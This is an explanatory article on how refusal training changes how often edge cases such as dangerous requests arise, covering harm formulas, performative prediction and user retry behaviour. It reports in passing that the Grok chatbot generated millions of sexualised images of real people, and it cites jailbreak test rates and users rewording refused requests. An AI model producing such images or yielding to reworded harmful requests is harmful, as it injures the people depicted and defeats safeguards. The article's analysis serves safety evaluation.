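# How training an AI system for edge cases changes how often those cases arise

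## What it means for training to change how often a case arises

An *edge case* is a situation that comes up rarely in ordinary use but matters a great deal, and that developers specially train an AI system to handle. Examples include a request for help with a weapon, a user who mentions suicide, and a command that would wipe a company's files. The training is meant to improve the system's response when an edge case comes up, but it can also change how often the case comes up, because users adjust to the system's responses and the system itself starts to act differently.

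Suppose a developer trains an image chatbot to refuse requests to undress people in photographs. Training a model to decline certain requests is called *refusal training*. Some users who used to make these requests give up after the first refusal. Others reword the request and try again, and a few take the photograph to a different product. The chatbot may receive fewer such requests the next month, or more, and the developer can't tell which from how well it refuses them.

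Real counts of this sort exist for a much simpler chatbot. From early 2021, the pornography site Pornhub showed a warning to users in the United Kingdom who entered search terms associated with child sexual abuse. In March 2022 it added a chatbot, built by the Internet Watch Foundation, a child-protection charity, which pointed those users to an anonymous counselling service. The chatbot's replies were prewritten, not learned through training, but it responded at the point where a trained model would refuse. Scanlan, Prichard and colleagues (2024), in *reThink Chatbot Evaluation*, compared searches in July of three years. In 2021, with the warning alone, 0.101% of searches triggered it. The share was 0.080% in 2022, with the chatbot running, and 0.0875% in 2023, with the chatbot switched off. The fall and partial rise are loosely consistent with a deterrent effect. However, the evaluators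 had no counts from before the warning, the warning's wording changed twice in the two months before the chatbot was switched off, and they could not see whether searchers went to other sites.

### Prevalence, failure and harm

*Prevalence* is how often an edge case occurs, and the figure means little without its denominator: per message, per user, or per person with the underlying need. The *conditional failure rate* is how often the system responds badly, given that the edge case has occurred. Together with the amount of use and the damage that a bad response does, they give the expected harm over some period:

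expected harm = uses × prevalence × conditional failure rate × severity

If prevalence is per message, then "uses" means messages. Severity is the average harm per bad response.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot handles 10 million messages a month, and one in a thousand asks for dangerous material, which makes 10,000 requests. The model wrongly complies with 10% of them, causing 1,000 units of harm if each bad response counts as one unit. Refusal training then halves the failure rate to 5%. If requests keep arriving at the old rate, harm falls to 500 units. If prevalence doubles because refused users try again, the model gives 1,000 bad responses to 20,000 requests, and harm is the same as before training. If prevalence halves because users learn not to ask, harm falls to 250 units. In all three cases, the developer's test of the model would show the same improvement, from 10% to 5%.

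If severity stays the same, training that divides the failure rate by some factor reduces harm only if the number of cases grows by less than that factor. But severity may well change. People who keep asking after a refusal are probably the most determined, so the remaining requests could be harder to refuse and have worse consequences than those the developer tested.

### What a fixed set of cases can measure

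In a standard safety test, developers give two models the same set of cases and compare the responses. Because the cases are fixed, the result is a conditional failure rate, which measures how often a model fails when a case arises but not how often the case arises. In September 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber "jailbreak" tests (attempts to get round a model's safeguards), while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If every request that got past the models counts as a failure, the rate fell from 41% to 8.5%. The number of such attempts would have to grow almost fivefold for as many to succeed as before, but the test result would be the same whether attempts grew or shrank after release. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, similarly found that Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single-turn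 harmful requests somewhat more often than its recent models, but this result doesn't show how many such requests Claude receives.

A test's error rates can differ from those in ordinary use even when its cases come from real traffic. For one test in the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI used difficult conversations from actual use, focusing on cases that earlier models had handled poorly. The company warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic".

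Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) came closer to real conditions in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took a random sample of ChatGPT conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Edge cases appear in such a sample at their natural frequency, so the share of bad replies estimates prevalence multiplied by the conditional failure rate. OpenAI's forecast of about 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore an estimate of the two multiplied together, not of how often users ask for harassment.

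The conversations still come from people who were using the old model. To measure how much that matters, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment and from GPT-5.2's. They concluded that, across 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the change of conversations alone would have made a forecast wrong by a factor of about 2.5 at most. That is much smaller than the method's worst error, a 21-fold underestimate caused mostly by imperfect simulation, but larger than the factor of two that eliminated the benefit in the invented example. The 2.5 figure also combines the new model's effect on conversations with the effect of anything else that changed between the two releases.

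### How the denominator can reverse the conclusion

An *intent* is one person wanting one thing, and an *attempt* is one message pursuing it, so one intent can produce many attempts. Suppose 1,000 people want a forbidden image. Before refusal training, each of them asks the same chatbot once. After training, 400 take the request to another product, and the other 600 ask the chatbot three times each. The chatbot has 100,000 users and handles a million messages a month both before and after training.

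| Prevalence measured as | Before training | After training | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per message | 1,000 of 1,000,000 (0.10%) | 1,800 of 1,000,000 (0.18%) | Worse |
| Users who make the request | 1,000 of 100,000 (1.0%) | 600 of 100,000 (0.6%) | Better |
| People with the need who ask any product | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | No change |

Every row is correct. The harm formula multiplies the per-message figure by the number of messages. The last row is closest to what happens in the world at large, but the developer cannot compute it from its own logs. The 400 people who left illustrate *displacement*, in which the edge case moves to another product or setting instead of disappearing.

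Failure rates have the same problem. Suppose the training cut failures from 10% to 5% per attempt. The chatbot then produces 90 forbidden images a month instead of 100, a drop of only 10% even though the failure rate halved. A user who now asks three times has about a 14% chance of getting at least one forbidden image (1 − 0.95³, if the attempts succeed or fail independently), up from 10% when users asked only once.

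It is hard to tell from Pornhub's logs how many people triggered warnings. Scanlan and colleagues report that between 0.05% and 0.12% of searches triggered a warning, compared with between 0.13% and 0.17% of sessions. Each session was defined by a browser cookie and could last months, and one person could have several. Of the 2.18 million sessions with at least one warning, almost 82% had only one. Perhaps most of these people stopped making such searches, or some may have come back in a private browsing window and been recorded as a new session. The evaluators think double counting doesn't fully explain this pattern, but they had no way to count individuals.

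### How training can change prevalence

Training can change how often a case arises in four ways. The same users may act differently, by giving up, rewording a request or asking for help sooner. The mix of users may change as some leave and others arrive. The system's own actions may lead to different situations. For example, a coding agent that has learned to make backups will less often face a deletion that nobody can undo. Finally, the next training set may change, because developers draw it from traffic that has changed.

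*Neural Generation Meets Real People* (2020) provides an early measurement of the first route. It describes a talking assistant that a Stanford team built for Amazon's Alexa Prize competition, and compares scripted replies to offensive remarks. When the bot asked users by name why they had made the remark, 64% made another in the same conversation. When it used their name, politely avoided the subject and moved on to another, 35% did. If those probabilities held after every offence, a conversation with at least one offensive remark would contain about 2.8 on average if the bot asked why, and 1.5 if it changed the subject. Asking why would therefore nearly double the number of cases the bot had to deal with.

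Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, is an example of a system whose users changed. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images of real people, X limited Grok's image generation there to paying subscribers. According to *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, verified users accounted for 22% of generations before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. The share of images showing people in minimal attire fell from about half to under 10% by the middle of the month. New safeguards probably explain much of that drop, but the before and after figures also describe different groups of users, and the brief does not separate the two causes.

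*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of research on such feedback, illustrates the effect on the training set with a bank that lends according to a model's predictions. The bank's later records cover only the loans it approved, so the next model learns nothing about the applicants the bank turned away.

### Other reasons the numbers move

*Performative prediction* is the mathematical theory of models whose deployment changes the data they later receive. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) point out in *Performative Prediction* that the theory covers only changes caused by deployment. Anyone working with real logs has to separate that cause from several others.

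*Exogenous drift* is change in the data that would have happened whatever model the developer had deployed. Fybish and Susnjak contrast an ageing population, which changes a hospital's mix of patients regardless of its software, with a triage system that changes which patients turn up. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) found in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before 31 December 2025 and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that followed. They trace the surge to Musk, who had shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. These figures count images, so they are only a rough indication of the number of requests. But if xAI had released a newly trained model on 31 December, anyone who simply compared the counts before and after would have attributed a fourteenfold rise to the model.

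Drift also occurs outside celebrity stunts. Williams and colleagues found that, for the median category, misbehaviour rates varied more over the life of a single ChatGPT model than between one model and the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions complicate that comparison.

Poor generalisation is a different problem, in which a model responds badly to a kind of case that its training did not cover. It shows up in the conditional failure rate even if prevalence does not change. OpenAI acknowledges this risk in the change log of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), cautioning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. The two problems can make each other worse. If refused users invent new wordings, the training has changed which cases arise, and the model may then fail on the new wordings.

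Relabelling can also change the count, because somebody has redefined the category. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI merged its "hate" and "harassment" tests to remove overlaps. If a developer merged its traffic counts in the same way, a message that used to fall under both headings would count once, and the total would drop even if users typed exactly what they had before. OpenAI advises against comparing scores across its reports because the policies, graders and datasets behind them change.

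### When a change is good

Fewer cases can mean that training has deterred people from seeking harmful material. More cases can also be a good sign, as an example of *escalation* shows. Escalation means handing a situation to a human, either by referring a user to outside help or by asking the user to approve an action. If a chatbot refers distressed users to help in a way they find useful, some may mention their distress earlier, when it is easier to treat. Crisis messages would then become more common, but the average crisis would be less severe. Users who dislike the referral may instead stop mentioning their distress, so the logs would contain fewer crisis messages even though those users were no better off.

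The main reason to distrust a fall in cases is that they may have moved elsewhere. After the restrictions on X, AI Forensics found that people could still make sexualised images of individuals on Grok's separate website and app, which the restrictions did not cover. *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) reports something similar in the wider market for fake explicit images. After the US passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent, posts on a request board on the forum 4chan rose well above the number estimated without the law. Of the posts the researchers sampled, 86.1% requested fake explicit images of people who had not consented to them.

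## The mathematics of models that change their own data

A refusal policy can set off a loop. The model changes what people send, their new messages enter the next training set, and the next model changes their behaviour again. Performative prediction describes this loop mathematically. One of its main results is that repeated retraining converges if people respond weakly enough to changes in the model, though sometimes it converges to a model that does worse than one the developer never tried.

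### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Social scientists described this problem long before machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because people would act on any authoritative forecast and so alter the outcome. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) described a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and rush to withdraw their money. Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false belief that leads people to act in ways that make it true. In a footnote, he named the opposite the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event does not happen.

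In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied to Morgenstern. Suppose that publishing a forecast ŷ, a number between 0 and 1, leads to the outcome R(ŷ), also between 0 and 1. If R is continuous, its graph must meet the line where outcome equals forecast, so at least one forecast comes true after publication. For example, suppose a forecast of 50% for a candidate produces a vote of 58%, and a forecast of 60% sends some voters to the underdog and produces 56%. Then some forecast between 50% and 60% is correct.

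The argument shows that such a forecast exists, but finding it is harder because the forecaster would have to know R, including how far people will believe the forecast, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of markets under uncertainty, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it rests on a very narrow class of data.

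Robert Lucas objected to economic policy models in 1976 because relationships estimated under one policy can break down when people adjust to a new one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats this "Lucas critique" as a precursor of performative prediction. The critique applies directly to a developer who estimates the prevalence of dangerous requests from last year's logs and assumes that it will stay the same under a stricter model.

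### The distribution map and repeated retraining

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the idea into machine learning. The word "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where it applies to statements such as "I apologise", because saying the words is the act of apologising rather than a description of the world (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026, *Dissecting Performative Prediction*).

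In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss on a fixed distribution of data, where the loss is a number that measures how bad a response is. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replaced the fixed distribution with a *distribution map*, D(θ), which gives the data that follow the deployment of model θ. If a bank's model rates a borrower as risky, for instance, the bank charges more interest, and the higher payments make default more likely. The average loss of a model on the data that its own deployment produces is its *performative risk*:

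PR(θ) = average loss of model θ on data from D(θ)

Changing θ therefore changes both the responses and the cases that call for them. Most developers do not know D(θ) and simply retrain on recent data. In the theory, each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced:

θₜ₊₁ = the model with the lowest average loss on data from D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if this step returns the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.

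Retraining does not always reach a stable model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues describe a case in which the outcome is 1 whenever the prediction is below ½ and 0 otherwise. Retraining then alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever. No stable prediction exists because the outcome jumps at ½, whereas the 1954 argument requires it to change continuously with the prediction.

Their main theorem gives a condition that rules out such behaviour. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

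ε < γ / β

The *sensitivity* ε is the most that the data distribution can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The earth mover's distance measures this movement as the smallest average shift that would turn one distribution into the other. The *strong convexity* γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point. The *smoothness* β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change by one unit.

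The proof combines two limits. Because the loss is sharply curved, the best model moves by at most β/γ for each unit of change in the data. The data move by at most ε for each unit of change in the model. One round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it exceeds 1, each round may move the model further away.

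Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the three assumptions does not hold. They also simulated a lender whose applicants adjust their finances to get a better score. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and diverged when they responded strongly. The theorem does not apply directly to large language models, because their loss is not convex in their parameters. For chatbots, it is a guide to what makes a loop unstable, but it does not guarantee that one will settle.

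### A worked example: choosing how strict to be

An invented system shows why settling down is not enough. Its only setting is its strictness θ, the share of edge cases that it refuses, from 0 to 1. Prevalence, measured per message, depends on strictness:

p(θ) = 0.2 + bθ

The loss is

p(1 − θ) + θ²/2

The first term counts edge cases that get through. The second is the penalty for needless refusals, which grows faster as the system becomes stricter. A prevalence of 20% is far above real rates, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.

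A developer who treats p as fixed looks for the point where the slope of the loss, θ − p, is zero. The answer is θ = p, so with p = 0.2 the developer chooses a strictness of 0.20. Deployment then changes the prevalence, and the next retraining sets strictness equal to the new figure:

θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + bθₜ

If strictness deters cases, with b = −0.1, successive models have a strictness of 0.20, 0.18 and 0.182, settling near 0.18. If strictness attracts cases, with b = +0.1, the sequence is 0.20, 0.22 and 0.222, settling near 0.22. In general, the stable value is 0.2/(1 − b).

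To find the optimum, the developer has to put p(θ) into the loss before minimising it. The slope then has an extra term:

(θ − p) + b(1 − θ)

It is zero at θ = (0.2 − b)/(1 − 2b), which gives 0.25 when strictness deters cases and 0.125 when it attracts them.

| Effect of strictness on prevalence | Stable strictness | Loss there | Optimal strictness | Loss there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deters cases (b = −0.1) | 0.182 | 0.1653 | 0.25 | 0.1625 |
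| Attracts cases (b = +0.1) | 0.222 | 0.1975 | 0.125 | 0.1938 |
| Strongly attracts cases (b = +0.5) | 0.40 | 0.320 | 0 | 0.200 |

Retraining errs in opposite directions because it leaves out the term b(1 − θ), whose sign depends on how people respond. When strictness deters cases, retraining produces a model that is too lenient, because it ignores that a little more strictness would reduce next month's requests. Any drop in cases also lowers their prevalence in the training data, which makes the next model more lenient. When strictness attracts cases, retraining produces a model that is too strict, because it ignores the extra cases that a little more strictness would bring. Those cases then enter the training data and make the next model stricter still.

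With b = ±0.1, the mistake raises the loss by less than 2%, even though the settings differ a good deal. The loss is nearly flat around its lowest point, so moderate errors in strictness raise it only slightly. With b = +0.5, retraining still converges, because in this example the theorem requires only that b lie between −1 and 1. But it settles at a strictness of 0.40 with twice the original prevalence, and its loss is 60% higher than if the system had never refused anything.

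### Why a stable model can be a poor one

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways for a new model to reduce performative risk. *Learning* means responding better to the current data, and *steering* means changing the data so that they are easier to handle. In the example, suppose that strictness deters cases and retraining has settled at a strictness of 0.182, with a loss of 0.1653. A model with a strictness of 0.25 would have a loss of 0.1676 on the existing data, so an ordinary offline comparison would reject it. But deploying it would lower prevalence from 18.2% to 17.5%. This steering effect would reduce the loss by 0.0051 to 0.1625, which is lower than the current model's.

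Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A developer can check that a model is stable by retraining it on the data it produces and seeing whether it changes. To confirm that the model is optimal, the developer would need to know how every alternative model performs on the data that alternative would produce, as Kehrenberg and colleagues note.

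The sequence of retrained models does not even show whether the optimum is above or below the value where retraining settles. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give the example of a biased coin whose bias grows with the confidence of the model's forecast. With suitable numbers, retraining follows the same rule as in the strictness example with b = +0.1, θₜ₊₁ = 0.2 + 0.1θₜ, and also settles at 0.222. But the optimum is 0.125 for strictness and 0.25 for the coin, because a more confident forecast makes the coin more predictable.

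A second theorem by the same group shows that the stable and optimal models are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when the data change by one unit. In the strictness example, this limit is twice the size of b. For b = ±0.1 the limit is 0.2, and the actual gaps are about 0.07 and 0.10. For b = +0.5 the limit is 1, which rules out no possible gap because strictness only runs from 0 to 1.

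When people respond strongly to predictions, a stable model can be the worst one possible. Perdomo proves this for forecasts that are perfectly *calibrated*, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time. If an event's chance of happening always equals the published forecast, a forecast of 50% is perfectly calibrated, and no other forecast would fit the resulting data better. Yet its average squared error is 0.25, the highest possible in this case, while a forecast of 100% would also come true and have no error.

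A weakness of the performative optimum is that it depends entirely on what the loss measures. In the strictness example, displacement to another product lowers the loss exactly as much as deterrence does. Any steering that reduces the measured loss counts as an improvement, so a developer who aims for performative optimality needs a loss that includes harm outside the product.

### Hardt's stable signal

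The convergence theorem covers weak feedback. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when the model's influence on the data is strong. The analysis assumes that the average outcome for an input x has two parts:

average outcome = a·f\*(x) + b·f(x)

The function f\* is the *stable signal*, the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and a is its strength. The function f is the deployed model's prediction, and b is the strength of the feedback. In Hardt's example, x is a video, the outcome is how long people watch it, and f\* is its quality. The platform promotes videos with high predicted watch times, so a high prediction increases the actual watch time.

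Hardt takes the squared error as the loss and adds a penalty δ·f(x)² for large predictions. Each retraining then follows an exact update rule:

fₜ₊₁ = (a·f\* + b·fₜ) / (1 + δ)

Without the penalty, this has the same form as the rule in the strictness example, with a·f\* in place of 0.2. Retraining converges if the size of b is less than 1 + δ, and it then settles at

a·f\* / (1 + δ − b)

This is a multiple of the stable signal, whatever the first model was. If viewing depends 10% on quality and 90% on the platform's ranking, then a = 0.1 and b = 0.9, and retraining without a penalty settles on f\* itself. The error shrinks by only a tenth each round, so removing nine-tenths of it takes 22 rounds.

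Adding a penalty of this kind is called *regularisation*, and developers normally use it to keep a model from fitting noise. Here it damps the feedback loop. With a = 0.1 and b = 2, retraining without the penalty doubles the model's distance from the stable point every round. A penalty of δ = 4 reduces the distance by 60% every round, and the model settles at about one-thirtieth of f\*, so it ranks videos correctly but its scores are far too small. Rescaling the predictions to a fixed overall size after each round also recovers the right ranking, for positive feedback of any strength.

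A platform that only sorts videos can tolerate scores of the wrong size, but if a safety filter refuses every message with a score above a fixed cut-off, shrunken scores would let dangerous messages through.

The ranking itself can go wrong if feedback is stronger for some inputs than for others, a case Hardt also works out. Without a penalty, each input's stable score is its stable signal divided by (1 − b), where b is the strength of feedback for that input. Suppose one input has a stable signal of 0.10 and feedback of 0.9, and another has 0.12 and 0.5. Retraining gives them scores of 1.0 and 0.24, which reverses their true order. Uneven feedback seems likely for edge cases, since people trying to get round a safeguard probably react to a model more than ordinary users do.

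Regularisation could also correct the error in the strictness example, but only if the developer knows how users respond. With an extra penalty of δθ²/2, retraining settles exactly at the optimum when δ is 0.7 if strictness attracts cases, or −0.3 if it deters them, which makes the penalty a reward for strictness. To choose between a penalty and a reward, the developer needs an estimate of b, and two successive retrainings are enough to provide one in Hardt's model.

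### Why reweighting inputs leaves the best answers unchanged

Deployment can change which inputs arrive as well as what follows from them. Hardt proves that, under certain conditions, a change in the frequency of inputs makes no difference to retraining. The proof writes the average loss as a sum over all possible inputs:

sum over x of: (frequency of x) × (average loss on x if the model answers f(x))

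An unrestricted model can give each input its own answer without affecting the others, so the developer can minimise each term of the sum separately. Multiplying a term by a positive frequency doesn't change which answer minimises it. The best answer to x therefore depends only on the outcomes that follow x. Hardt extends the argument to other losses, including the one developers use to train language models on text.

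Suppose refusing is the right response to a certain wording 90% of the time. The best estimate of that probability is 0.9 whether the wording appears in one message in a hundred or one in a million. If refusal training drives away half the people who send that wording and changes nothing else, an ideal retrained model will treat the remaining messages as before.

The result requires every input to keep appearing, however rarely. If an input vanishes from the data, its term in the sum is zero, so every answer to it scores equally well. The argument also assumes unlimited data and a model flexible enough to answer every input separately.

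### When frequency still matters

Real models have limited capacity, so improving the answer to one input can worsen the answer to another. Training then tends to favor the more frequent kind of input. Peet-Pare, Hegde and Fyshe (2022), in *Long Term Fairness for Minority Groups via Performative Distributionally Robust Optimization*, showed this with artificial data, 80% from one group and 20% from another. A simple linear model could classify either group perfectly on its own but not both at once. After 30 rounds of retraining, with simulated people adjusting to the model, accuracy was about 0.89 for the majority and 0.54 for the minority. Training the model to do well on the worst-case mixture of data near the observed one raised minority accuracy to between 0.66 and 0.67, but lowered majority accuracy to between 0.69 and 0.74 and reduced overall accuracy. A large language model has far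 more capacity, so the conflict should be milder, but the experiment shows that retraining can settle on a model that handles rare cases badly.

Even a flexible model is less accurate when data are scarce. Suppose a model should refuse requests with a certain wording 90% of the time. An estimate of that rate from 1,000 examples has a typical error of about one percentage point, while an estimate from ten examples has a typical error of more than nine points. Successfully deterring such requests can therefore leave a developer with too few examples to learn from.

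The strictness example breaks another of the proof's conditions, because the same threshold applies to every message. Suppose two kinds of edge case each make up 10% of messages and share one strictness setting. With the same loss as before, the best setting is the sum of the two prevalences, 0.20. If the second kind falls to 5% and nothing about the first kind changes, retraining lowers the shared setting to 0.15. The system then misses 85% of the first kind instead of 80%.

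A related problem arises when people with different purposes send the same words. Suppose a phrase appears in 90% of dangerous messages and 5% of harmless ones. If 1% of all messages are dangerous, a message containing the phrase has a 15% chance of being dangerous. If deterrence halves the share of dangerous messages, the chance falls to 8%. A filter that refuses anything above 10% should then answer these messages, which it used to refuse. Hardt's result does not cover this change, because the same input now has a different chance of being dangerous.

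The frequency of edge cases always affects total harm, as in the formula for expected harm. The frequencies in Hardt's sum determine the size of the total without affecting which answers are best. More edge cases therefore mean more harm, even from a model that already gives the best possible answer to each one.

### People who respond gradually

The basic theory assumes that people react to a new model at once and that earlier models leave no trace. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, drop that assumption. In their *stateful* version, each round's data depend on both the current model and the previous round's data. One form of this is a gradual response, in which a fixed share s of the data adjusts each round and the rest stays as it was:

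new data = (1 − s) × old data + s × D(θ)

Suppose that in the strictness example s is a quarter, a round is a month, and a developer raises strictness from 0 to 0.25. If strictness deters cases, prevalence will eventually fall from 20% to 17.5%. After one month it will have fallen only to 19.4%, so a comparison made then would capture a quarter of the effect. It takes about eight months for 90% of the fall to occur.

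Retraining also takes more rounds to approach the stable point when the data responds gradually. For b = −0.1, each round removes 90% of the remaining distance if the data responds immediately. If a quarter of the data adjusts each month, each monthly retraining removes only about 27%.

In other settings memory can make the loop unstable. Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε is below γ/(β + γ), where ε now limits the influence of both the old data and the model. This is stricter than the original condition of γ/β, because a change can feed into the next round through both the old data and the new model. In one of their examples β and γ are equal, so the original condition would allow any ε below 1. But the two effects add up, so each change in the model is 2ε times the previous one. At ε = 0.6, each change is 20% larger than the last.

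Groups can also learn about a model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated three groups of loan applicants, the first responding to the current model, the second to the previous one and the third to the one before that. Over the first ten rounds, the quickest group received about 2.4% more favourable decisions than the slowest. The difference disappeared as the model settled. With a chatbot, a few users might discover a way round a new safeguard within hours while others hear of it weeks later, so early logs would mostly record the quickest users.

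A developer can instead wait until the data stop changing before retraining each model. In the simulation, this *delayed* method took fewer retrainings than the ordinary one when responses were weak or moderate, but it always took more time. It would also make the response easier to measure, since the data would reflect the full response to one model instead of a mixture of responses to several.

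To account for memory, Brown and colleagues define the best model as the one with the lowest long-run loss, measured on the data that would emerge if the developer kept that model in place indefinitely. They acknowledge that it is hard to verify in practice whether people respond by a fixed rule, or how sensitive that rule is, and they advise reading their guarantees as conditional on these assumptions.

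More recent work weakens these assumptions. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It defines a sequence of models as stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced. Hardt allows both the stable signal and the feedback to drift over time. If the penalty is large enough compared with the feedback, the influence of the first model still fades, although retraining may never settle because its target keeps moving.

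### Self-fulfilling and self-negating responses

How a feedback loop behaves depends on whether the feedback is positive or negative. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give an example of each. A platform that predicts people will like a video displays it prominently, so more people watch it and the prediction is self-fulfilling. A navigation service that predicts light traffic on a road sends drivers there, so the road fills up and the prediction is self-negating.

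In the strictness example, the feedback is self-fulfilling if strictness attracts cases. Each retrained model is then stricter than the last, and the sequence approaches its stable point from one side. If strictness deters cases, the feedback is self-negating, and retraining alternately overshoots and undershoots the stable point, as in the sequence 0.20, 0.18, 0.182. When the self-negating response is very strong, the corrections can be larger than the errors, so the model swings back and forth without settling. A very strong self-fulfilling response can push the model steadily in one direction, or it can create several stable points, in which case the outcome depends on where the process started.

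Palacio-Vera traces the two patterns to two kinds of people. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers avoiding a busy road. Among trackers, a forecast that people fully believe can come true even if it would have been wrong had nobody published it.

A developer is more likely to miss a self-fulfilling loop, because the data appear to confirm the policy. Merton wrote that such a prophecy "perpetuates a reign of error", since its author can cite events as proof of having been right all along. If strict refusals provoke more attempts, the logs will contain more dangerous requests, and the increase will seem to justify the strictness that caused it. In a self-negating loop, the safeguard deters dangerous requests, and their rarity then looks like evidence that it was never necessary.

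## Refusal training and what users do after a refusal

Whether stricter refusals attract or deter dangerous requests depends on what people do after a chatbot refuses. They may drop the matter, try again, stop using the product or take the request to another system. Each response affects the number of attempts and the number of intents differently, and a developer often can't tell from the logs which one occurred.

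### Four responses to a refusal

| Response | Attempts in the developer's logs | What happens to the intent | Later traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the matter | One | It ends unanswered | The user stays and may make fewer such requests |
| Retry or reword | Two or more | It may end with an answer | The user stays and adds to the count of dangerous requests |
| Stop using the product | One | It ends unanswered | All of the user's messages disappear, including harmless ones |
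| Go to another system | One | It continues elsewhere | The user may stay for other tasks |

If the user doesn't retry, the logs contain a single refused request and nothing after it. The developer may later see whether the user comes back, but even a user who does may have found the refused material elsewhere.

When users leave after a refusal, prevalence also changes because the total number of messages falls. Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000 dangerous requests among a million messages, and clumsy refusals of innocent questions drive away a tenth of the harmless traffic. Dangerous requests then rise from 0.10% to 0.11% of messages, although their number stays the same.

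*MonitrLLM* (2026), a pilot study that collected users' comments along with their conversations, shows that such behaviour is hard to interpret, because neither silence nor a long conversation reliably indicates whether people got what they wanted. The study concerns inadequate answers, not refusals, but users had a similar choice between giving up, switching tools and sending more messages to fix the problem. One participant abandoned a long coding session because it had become too much work. Another went back to simple tasks that ChatGPT could do well. A third sent 16 follow-ups and rated the conversation 4 out of 5, but mentioned in a separate note that about 10% of the content was inaccurate.

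### Counting attempts and intents

Suppose a model refuses each attempt with probability r, and a refused user tries again with probability q. A second attempt happens only if the model refuses the first and the user persists, which has probability rq. A third attempt has probability (rq)², and so on. Adding these up gives

attempts per intent = 1 + rq + (rq)² + … = 1/(1 − rq)

Each attempt has a 1 − r chance of getting an answer, so

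share of intents eventually answered = (1 − r)/(1 − rq)

With r = 0.8 and q = 0.5, each intent produces 1.67 attempts on average, and a third of intents eventually get an answer. A developer who looked only at the 80% refusal rate would expect a fifth of intents to get one.

Suppose refusal training raised r from 0.5 to 0.8. Attempts per intent would rise from 1.33 to 1.67, so the logs would contain 25% more dangerous requests even though no more people wanted anything dangerous. The share of intents answered would fall by half, from two-thirds to one-third, while the failure rate per attempt would fall by 60%, from 50% to 20%. The training would therefore be worthwhile despite the increase in requests, but less effective than the failure rate per attempt suggests. The benefit would disappear entirely if the new refusals also made users more persistent, raising q from 0.5 to 0.875.

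The formulas assume that every attempt has the same chance of refusal, whatever happened before, and that every refused user is equally likely to retry. Real attempts probably aren't independent in this way, because a model may refuse the same request every time, or a new wording may improve the user's chances. The table compares three possibilities. In each, the model refuses 80% of first attempts and half of refused users retry.

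| What happens to retries | Attempts per intent | Intents eventually answered |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses every retry | 1.80 | 20% |
| The model refuses 80% of retries | 1.67 | 33% |
| The model refuses 60% of retries | 1.57 | 43% |

The share of intents answered more than doubles from the top row to the bottom, while the number of attempts falls slightly. A developer who counts attempts therefore learns little about how many people succeeded. To find that out, the developer needs to group the attempts by person and by request.

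The refusal probability can also change without any announcement. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked several models to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2% to 3.9%, and GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost all topics. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing Israel-related text much more often. These rates are for encyclopedia text and don't apply to dangerous requests, but the August change shows that someone who retries a few weeks later may face a different refusal probability.

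### What users do next in chat logs

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used existing logs to measure the effect of a refusal on users. This avoids refusing requests at random, which would require the developer to answer some requests that its policy forbids. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same model may refuse a request in one conversation and answer it in another. For example, a version of GPT-4 received an identical request for a cartoon script in ten conversations, refusing it nine times and answering it once. Comparing what users do after refusals and after answers to near-identical prompts separates the effect of the refusal from the effect of the request.

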